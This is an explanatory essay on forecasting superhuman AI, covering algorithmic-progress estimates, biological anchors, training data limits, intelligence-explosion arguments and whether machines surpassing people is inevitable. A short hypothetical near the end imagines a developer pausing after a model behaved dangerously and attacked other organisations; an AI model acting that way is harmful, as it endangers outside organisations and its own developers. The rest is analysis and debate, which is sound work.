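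In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where the gains came from. Estimates for 2012 to 2023 implied a 22,000-fold improvement. When the researchers retrained small models without important innovations, they could explain less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature explained less than another factor of 10, bringing the total explained to below a factor of 100.

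Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, networks that read text one piece at a time, with transformers, which process a whole passage together. The advantage of transformers grows with training compute. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small model, and the saving doubles with every tenfold increase in scale. A developer working at a million times the scale would then need 128 times less compute. Anyone who looked only at the largest models would see efficiency rise year after year as those models grew, even if nobody had invented anything since. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a total gain of 6,930 times by taking scale into account.

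Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). The paper estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Developers who are catching up have advantages that the leader lacked, such as knowing that the goal is achievable and being able to train a small model on a better model's answers.

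| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Known innovations, 2012 to 2023 | less than 1.5 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large models | The same period, with the effect of scale | about 2.2 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to reach a given loss | almost 3 times |
| Scher | Compute to match an ability already reached | perhaps 60 times |

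If a training run costs $100 million today, matching its result in a year would cost about $67 million at the lowest estimated rate and less than $2 million at the highest. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. A small laboratory that wants to copy last year's best model should expect faster gains than a company trying to build the first model of its kind.

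These measurements all undermine the idea that a fixed number of operations per second corresponds to a fixed level of ability. The same hardware supports more ability each year as methods improve. Gundlach's result also makes it hard to separate the contributions of software and hardware, since the most important new method helped developers with a lot of compute much more than it helped others.

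### When ability and compute come apart

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably needed less training compute, although it was better at mathematics and programming. Epoch AI had to infer this because OpenAI had not published either model's training compute. It suggested that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute than training another very large model on text. The company started with a smaller model and used more of its compute on a later stage of training, in which the model practises reasoning through problems.

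This is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a more capable model always takes more compute, but it doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to scale up the new kind of training too, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-5.

The other case involves a single model, GPT-6 Astra, tested on ARC-AGI-3. The test puts the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. A model takes the test through a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

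The model had the same training in both tests, so neither training compute nor a better-trained network can explain the 37-point gap. Run-time compute might explain some of it, because a harness can affect how long a model works on a problem. The foundation uses the lower score to compare GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, since all of them can take the test with the standard harness.

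## What learning costs: training compute and data

Comparing a chip with a brain in operations per second leaves out learning. An adult brain has decades of experience, and it began life with a structure that evolution had shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A neural network starts with random numbers, so a developer who already owns a machine as fast as a brain still has to pay to train the network. The wait until somebody can afford that training is part of s, the delay between hardware parity and a machine as intelligent as a person.

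The simplest way to estimate the cost is to add up the computation in a human life. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, assumed that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to become fully productive. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, this gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

At peak speed, a single Rubin GPU would take about eight years to perform that many operations, and the Colossus 2 data centre would take 11 minutes.

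### Training runs larger than a lifetime

Developers passed this total several years ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so companies may well have completed larger runs without publishing the figures. Even the published estimates are rough. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI relied mainly on Anthropic's comments that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and its estimate ranges from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

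| If the brain performs | Computation in 10^9 seconds | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 10^22 FLOP | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 500 |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^26 FLOP | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 10^30 FLOP | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

By the central estimate, GPT-4's training used as much computation as the brains of 20 people perform while growing up, yet GPT-4 could not do everything that a 32-year-old can. So with the methods of 2023, a human lifetime's worth of computation was not enough to match a human adult, unless the brain performs far more than 10^15 FLOP/s. By the highest estimate in the table, no machine has been trained with anything close to the computation a person's brain performs while growing up.

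The totals also hide a difference in how the computation is spent. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running such a network takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as much, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter:

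6 × (1.75 × 10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

At human reading speed, about three tokens per second, GPT-3 needs 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the central estimate for the brain. But Cotra calculates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. A brain-sized network that learned as quickly as a child would need about as much total training compute as GPT-3, but nobody knows how to build one.

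### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra wanted to forecast when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, using six "biological anchors", quantities from biology that might indicate the answer.

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP above. Cotra thought this too low and raised the median a thousandfold. One reason was that AI systems needed far more experience than people. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, trained on the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. She then reduced the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have trained such a system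 already. That raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

The three neural-network anchors start from a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the central estimate for the brain. It has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is within the range of estimates for the brain's synapses. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. The cost of training is then:

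training compute = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. Cotra calls the seconds per example the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A few seconds are enough for predicting the next word, while running a company might require years. Cotra's short horizons last from a second to 17 minutes, her medium horizons up to about twelve days, and her long horizons up to 32 years. With a medium horizon of nine hours, or about 3 × 10^4 seconds, and 10^14 examples, the formula gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is her median for that anchor. She considered the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty.

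The genome anchor keeps the 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and the horizon of years, but sets the number of parameters to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all the nervous systems that led to humans. Cotra assumed that an average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons evolved, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

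| Anchor | Median, FLOP | Cotra's probability | Time on Colossus 2 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 11 weeks |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 210 years |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 63,000 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 630,000 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 billion years |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 trillion years |
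| More than any of these | none | 10% | none |

Cotra thought evolution's total computation was probably more than enough. She estimated that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than one second of evolution at the time when the first animals with neurons were tiny jellyfish-like creatures, yet AlphaStar could play a complicated strategy game well. Evolution also used far larger populations than an efficient search would need, and its selection signal was noisy because many well-adapted animals die by accident.

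To estimate dates, Cotra weighted the anchors by these probabilities and combined them with forecasts of what developers could afford. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, her main assumptions were that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her stated median was 2050.

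### Whether biology can price a different design

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but the other two are almost unknown and can't be inferred from the human brain.

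Yudkowsky compared computing power to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but brains and computers use energy so differently that nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. He expected brains and AI systems to use computation just as differently. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, so a brain must do a vast number of things in parallel, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. Some tasks that take a brain a lot of computation should therefore take a chip much less.

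Yudkowsky also thought that such estimates would mostly err by being too high. In about 2006, somebody argued that human-level AI was far away because evolution had used some 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky considered this a huge overestimate of the computation needed, even before anyone knew what would replace blind search, because researchers look for methods that need less computation and rarely forget them. He thought Cotra's estimates had the same fault. Her model allowed for better algorithms by steadily halving the compute required, but he doubted that real discoveries follow such a pattern. Applied to the past, the model seemed to imply that programmers with the methods of 2006 could have matched professional Go players by using 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo, the program that first did so. Gundlach later found that transformers save more compute at larger scales, which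 supports Yudkowsky on this point.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the anchors are more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. Once developers can afford to train an enormous model by brute force, somebody will probably build transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper route. The estimate is therefore a soft upper bound, and an unexpected discovery would only make the true date earlier. Cotra had similarly expected her model to overestimate the probability of transformative AI in the near term, when missing data or regulation might delay it, and to underestimate it in the long term, when people would probably have found another route.

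This answers the electricity comparison fairly well, because an upper bound does not require machines and brains to work alike. It still requires the brute-force method to succeed at some affordable scale. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply and doubted that the method would succeed. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3, trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not too different from GPT-3 was a strong contender to succeed. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4, which favours Karnofsky's view, but developers also changed how they train them, so nobody has tested Yudkowsky's exact guess.

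Yudkowsky also complained that Cotra's median was thirty years away, the same distance that Platt had joked AI forecasts always give. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts do not fit Platt's rule closely, and that his own median after reading the report was forty years away. He also thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI around 2010 had been impressively good compared with the common view that such AI was nowhere close.

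### How the forecast has aged

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right about most of the difficult questions but that her forecast was about twenty years too late. As she had assumed, AI improved largely because developers used more compute, and progress remained fairly smooth. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress. She had relied on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the necessary compute halved every 16 months, and then assumed an even slower rate because she expected transformative AI to be a harder target. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model.

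Alexander drew on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's model, which extended Cotra's to include AI speeding up AI research. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute, the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox put the actual factor at 10.7, with algorithms improving threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold. With the new figures, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 instead of 2043.

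A simplified calculation shows why this one error mattered so much. The medium-horizon anchor is 10^11 times GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At 3.6 times a year, closing that gap takes about 20 years, until 2040. (Cotra's own median was later mainly because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to larger anchors.) At 10.7 times a year, it takes less than 11 years, until 2031. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 2032. As with hardware parity, an error in the target matters much less, since making the anchor a thousand times larger adds just three years at the faster rate.

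The corrected date has not yet arrived, so it can't confirm the method. Alexander finds it plausible mainly because it agrees with what people in the field now expect, and they may be wrong. The calculation also assumes that spending will keep growing, which it cannot do for long at its recent rate. As for Yudkowsky, Alexander saw no change of method by 2026 large enough to make Cotra's measurements irrelevant. But Yudkowsky had also reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a faster one first. Alexander thought this was a basically sound reason to expect an earlier date, even though the existing methods turned out to be the faster route.

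### What a child hears and what a model reads

Training requires data as well as compute, and language models need far more text than people do. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, estimate that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so GPT-3's training text contained over 2,000 times as many words. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, over 100,000 times a child's total. Cotra's figure of 100 lifetimes for GPT-3 is lower because she imagined a person reading without a break for 32 years.

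Word counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. A child also sees and handles the things people talk about, and gets answers to questions. A language model also learns much that no child knows, such as contract law and dozens of programming languages.

The BabyLM competition tests how much of the gap comes from poor methods. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Many tried giving the model easy text before hard text, but this mostly didn't help. The organisers reported that, on the competition's tests, the winning entries of 2023 outperformed models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn a good deal of language from a child-sized amount of text. However, the tests mostly cover grammar and fairly simple comprehension, which is far from everything a 13-year-old can do with language.

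Learning from less text also doesn't necessarily take less compute, because compute can to some extent make up for missing data. A developer can, for instance, train a model on the same words many times. After the 2024 round, the organisers found a strong relationship between the compute an entrant used and its average score.

### Why data and compute grow together

In ordinary training, developers need both more parameters and more text to improve a model. A network with too few parameters can't store what additional text would teach it, while one with too many doesn't have enough text to set them well. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models of different sizes. They concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter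 model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used a similar amount of compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth as much text.

If N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With D = 20 × N, this becomes:

training compute = 0.3 × D^2

A hundred times as much compute therefore requires ten times as much text. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the amount of text must grow about 2.2-fold a year, much faster than people can write it.

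According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. The formula implies that using all 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach that level about two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, or around the beginning of 2028, which is within Epoch AI's range. Some will run short earlier because they train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. Others will delay the shortage by training on the same text several times.

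For the "simple math" argument, this means that brain-sized hardware may not lead to a brain-sized network. A network with 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse at the low end of the estimates, would need 2 × 10^15 tokens under the same rule, nearly seven times the whole stock.

### Learning without more human text

Adding more training text may also improve models less than it used to. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in algorithms, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of data alone.

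One answer to the shortage is to train on synthetic data, which is text written by a model, but errors can build up. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones and found that rare kinds of content disappeared first and that the text eventually became useless. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping human text in the mixture and discarding bad output, but they need a way to recognise it.

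Models can also learn from problems in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check an answer or run a program. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a model already trained on text was trained further using automatic checks, without human examples of how to reason. The model's accuracy on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

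This method uses computation in place of some human text. AlphaStar is an extreme example, since its 10,000 lifetimes of experience came from games that a computer could generate at will. The method is harder to use when nobody can check the result quickly. A model can attempt thousands of equations in an hour, but a plan for a new business may take years to succeed or fail. Cotra listed several ways to shorten that wait, such as asking people to rate the plan in advance or training the model on short steps of reasoning that it can combine. If those fail, the compute needed to learn such tasks moves closer to her estimates for medium and long horizons, which are thousands to millions of times her estimate for the short one.

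## From matching the brain to surpassing it, and whether that is inevitable

Suppose developers can afford the training and build a machine as intelligent as a person. The last step of the "simple math" argument is the claim that better chips will then make machines more intelligent than people. Faster chips would certainly make the machine think faster. A human-like mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would fit almost three years of thinking into a day, but it would still think the way people do.

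### A fast mind and a better mind

Vinge called a mind that is human-like but faster "weakly superhuman", and he used the example of a dog to show the limits of speed. At a million times normal speed, a dog's mind would live through a thousand years in about nine hours, but it still couldn't prove a theorem. A "strongly superhuman" mind would surpass people roughly as people surpass dogs. Vinge thought many speculations about superintelligence consider only the weak kind. He guessed that a strongly superhuman mind would consist of many cooperating parts, some of them very capable on their own.

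The comparison with a dog somewhat understates what a fast human-like mind could do, because people can write down what they discover and build on it. People went from the first farms to spaceflight in about ten thousand years with much the same brains. A fast human-like mind might therefore achieve far more than any living person could, even if it differed from a human mind only in speed.

A mind running on a computer can also be copied. Gwern points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that producing a world-champion Go player takes over 15 years of training and a search through millions of children, whereas anyone with a second computer can copy a Go program. The hardware that trains a system can run many copies of it. If a training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, takes 100 days, the machines perform about 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate for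 a brain, those machines could run about 58,000 copies. The copies could divide up a large project, although they would all have the same blind spots and some problems are hard to divide.

### Machines that design machines

Good expected machines to surpass people by redesigning themselves. The philosopher David Chalmers set out this argument as three premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is that people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, repeated redesign will produce AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

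Whether machines surpass human intelligence depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Brain emulation may not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

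The step from matching the brain to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. If the gain instead halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers acknowledged that returns might diminish like this.

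Faster hardware could also shorten each generation of chip development. Suppose that chip speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers expected physical limits to stop the process before it reached infinity. A more immediate problem is that the calculation counts only design time and leaves out the time needed to build factories.

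### Harder problems and slow experiments

Hanson and the philosopher Max More doubted this picture in their 1998 comments on Vinge. Hanson objected to the assumption that making a mind 1% smarter stays equally hard as the mind improves, because designers normally make the easy improvements first. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but the rise had not accelerated. Better software had made chip engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the chips had become harder to design.

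Hanson also argued that a single improvement in thinking speed would raise the world's output once but would not by itself make output grow faster afterwards. A defender could reply that computers did only a small share of the world's thinking in 1998, so their effect on growth would have been hard to see.

More believed that a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and work with slower people and companies. If a project takes 100 days, half spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks a million times faster still needs just over 50 days. Even if only ten days are waiting time, the project can go at most ten times faster. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and noted that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity clearly improved.

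His objection is stronger for medicine than for AI research. A drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond, while a faster computer finishes an AI experiment sooner. But AI experiments use the same scarce chips that the copies run on.

More also asked why human-level machines should quickly make themselves smarter when human scientists had not done so. One difference is that developers can copy a program, change it and test the result within days, which nobody can do with a brain.

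### Naam's calculation

In two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross's blog, the novelist Ramez Naam tried to quantify the difficulty of designing a mind. If that difficulty grows with the square of the mind's intelligence, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only an AI 70% as intelligent as itself. With twice the team's ability, it could design a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of its own intelligence.

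Gwern objected that the AI could reach 100% just by copying itself. The calculation also assumes that a team can design only its equal, although the team in the example has built something twice as intelligent.

Naam's follow-up post avoids the second problem by assuming that a designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. If the difficulty of building a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, a designer of intelligence I can build a mind of intelligence 2 × √I. The table compares this case with one where difficulty grows in direct proportion to intelligence, and one where each new designer has twice as much computing power as the last.

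| Generation | Proportional difficulty | Squared difficulty | Squared difficulty, computing power doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original designers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.7 | 16 |
| Limit | none | 4 | none |

If computing power is fixed and difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, intelligence levels off at four times that of the original designers. If difficulty grows exponentially, the limit is about three times. So Naam was right that the process converges under his assumptions. Gwern's main reply was that an AI need not have fixed resources, and the last column shows how much this matters. But the growth in that column requires somebody to keep doubling the computing power, so it will slow when money or electricity runs short.

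Gwern also pointed out that neither Good's nor Vinge's argument requires intelligence to grow forever. A mind four times as intelligent as a whole research team would change the world even if nobody could ever improve that mind.

Naam's assumption about difficulty is uncertain. He pointed to problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities, where the work needed for an exact answer can grow exponentially. In practice, people accept a very good answer instead. Gwern reports that by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

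### What extra intelligence is worth

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) concludes that a machine with vastly more computing power might still plan only slightly better than people. The paper treats intelligence mainly as the ability to predict the future and plan for it. Its test case is a simple chaotic equation, in which a tiny error in the starting value grows until the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting value a million times more accurately extended the useful forecast from 49 seconds to 74.

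That limits weather forecasting, but much valuable work does not require long-range forecasts. An engineer can add a thermostat to a building without predicting next month's temperatures. The same paper concedes that a machine only 3% better than an accountant could take the accountant's job.

Small advantages also add up. Gwern compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882. Under the rating formula, Komodo would score about 94% of the points in single games and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. In business or war, a competitor that makes slightly better decisions thousands of times could end up far ahead.

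### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an intelligence explosion. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reasons to expect them to become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent soon afterwards.

Thorstad argues that rapid growth often ends, so a forecaster has to show that it will last. A famous 1960 model implied that world population would become infinite in 2026. Ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, in today's money, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so companies kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research. Thorstad also points to physical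 limits and to bottlenecks, since one slow step can hold up an entire process.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and some other tasks, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. However, the chess and Go results depend on how performance is measured. Every 400 rating points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

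Thorstad then examines the arguments for an explosion. Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Chalmers thought Turing was only a little better than an average person at designing computers, but that this small difference enormously improved what he designed. Thorstad answers that one example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, cannot show that returns will stay high through many generations. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

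Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, uses a formula:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If a machine improves itself, optimization power grows with its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and reaches infinity at a finite date if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Bostrom supported falling recalcitrance by supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort rose, because it took many more researchers to keep chips improving.

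Recalcitrance might rise instead. CITP, Princeton University's technology policy centre, published a calculation in which intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its logarithm, so it grows barely faster than linearly.

Thorstad's evidence counts heavily against an explosion that continues through many orders of magnitude, but it bears much less on whether machines will surpass people at all. He accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, and a machine slightly more capable than the best scientists would satisfy step 5.

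### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Both sides of this dispute relied mostly on analogies, but economists can now try to measure the feedback directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Their model uses elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The condition is:

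direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

The direct effect is how strongly existing algorithms help or hinder the discovery of new ones. Suppose this effect is 0.3. Suppose also that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises AI ability by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in ability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total effect is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, which is below 1, so the feedback fades. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

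These numbers are only an illustration. For their own estimate, Cunningham and colleagues measured ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test results. They calculated that a one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a factor of 2.4, while 15% would give a factor of 4.

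By this estimate, AI research is not yet accelerating by itself, although the effect has been growing. The estimate is rough, partly because AI companies publish little of the necessary data. The effect could stop growing if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, or if people still have to choose the promising ideas. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without improving as fast at other useful work.

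Handing more research to AI does not necessarily make the research more productive. A company could let AI lead half of its projects and still progress only a little faster if it didn't have enough chips.

Fast progress does not prove that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Each improvement leads to more improvement in later development cycles if the number is above 1, but its effect dies away if the number is below 1. Growing budgets can produce rapid progress while the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also allows for self-improvement that only multiplies the speed of progress, or that soon dies out.

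### "If it can happen, it will"

A strong argument that machines will probably surpass people does not show that they inevitably will. Vinge based his case for inevitability on competition. He wrote that a government that forbids advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He applied the same reasoning to safety rules, arguing that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

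For example, each of two rivals is better off going ahead, whether the other goes ahead or holds back. Both therefore go ahead, even if both would prefer that neither did.

The reasoning fails if going ahead harms the developer more than it helps, or if rivals can make an agreement and check that everyone keeps it. Checking may be easier now than Vinge expected, since the largest training runs need data centres that use as much power as a city. But better algorithms make checking harder each year. If the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years, and many more organisations could afford it.

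A ban on AI research might also leave open Vinge's other routes to superhuman intelligence. Yet he thought that people were free to choose the conditions in which the singularity began. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start.

### What could stop it

Chalmers made a more careful claim, in which each premise holds only "absent defeaters". He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or active prevention. Lacking that capacity is not a defeater, so if people are unable to build such a machine, his argument is wrong. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) paraphrased "absent defeaters" as the absence of anything that might get in the way. Chalmers had ruled out this reading, which would reduce his conclusion to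 little more than the claim that the singularity will happen unless something stops it.

Under Chalmers's definition, defeaters include human choices, such as a loss of interest or an enforced government ban, and catastrophes, such as a nuclear war that destroys the chip industry. A technical limit, such as steeply diminishing returns, could also prevent a singularity, but it would do so by making one of the premises false. Chalmers admitted that a shortage of resources might count either as a bad circumstance, and so as a defeater, or as a sign that people never had the ability.

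In his reply to Chalmers, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) called superintelligence likely but not quite inevitable, because its probability depends on the probability of the defeaters. The novelist William Hertling made a related point in *the singularity is still closer than it appears* (2014), which argues that the singularity is closer than Naam thought. Hertling compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying several uncertain factors. If each of Chalmers's three premises had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 73% chance before accounting for the risk of a defeater.

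Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, which also leaves a long time for something to go wrong. A disaster with a 0.2% chance of happening each year has an 18% chance of happening within a century. A war or ban that stopped the work for 20 years would refute only a forecast with a date, since it would have to stop the work permanently to refute the claim that machines will eventually surpass people.

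### What a pause would show

Suppose a leading developer stops training its newest model for a month because an earlier version behaved dangerously. No law requires it to stop, and its rivals can use the month to catch up. Stopping would count against the strongest form of Vinge's claim by showing that competition does not always rule out restraint. The company could also have selfish reasons to stop, since a system that attacks other organisations is a danger to its developer too.

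But if the company adds safeguards and then continues, it delays its next model by only a month. If its rivals keep working and take the lead, the pressure Vinge described may also make the company less willing to stop again.

Regulation could slow several developers at once. Cunningham and colleagues think that political and regulatory limits could substantially slow deployment even if the technical conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are met. But preventing superintelligence altogether would require every developer capable of building it to stop permanently.

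## What "unforeseeable" means, and the arguments for it

People who expect machines to surpass human intelligence often add that nobody can foresee what would happen afterwards. But "unforeseeable" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others at all.

### Four different claims

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong unforeseeability | Nobody can know anything useful in advance about the world after a singularity, not even rough probabilities | A good reason to think one outcome likelier than another |
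| Unpredictable actions | Nobody can say exactly what a smarter mind will do | A person who regularly names its choices in advance |
| Incomprehensible thinking | People could not understand its reasons even with an explanation | People who learn its ideas and use them |
| Mild unforeseeability | People can understand such a world in advance less well than they could earlier changes | Forecasts as good as those people made before earlier upheavals |

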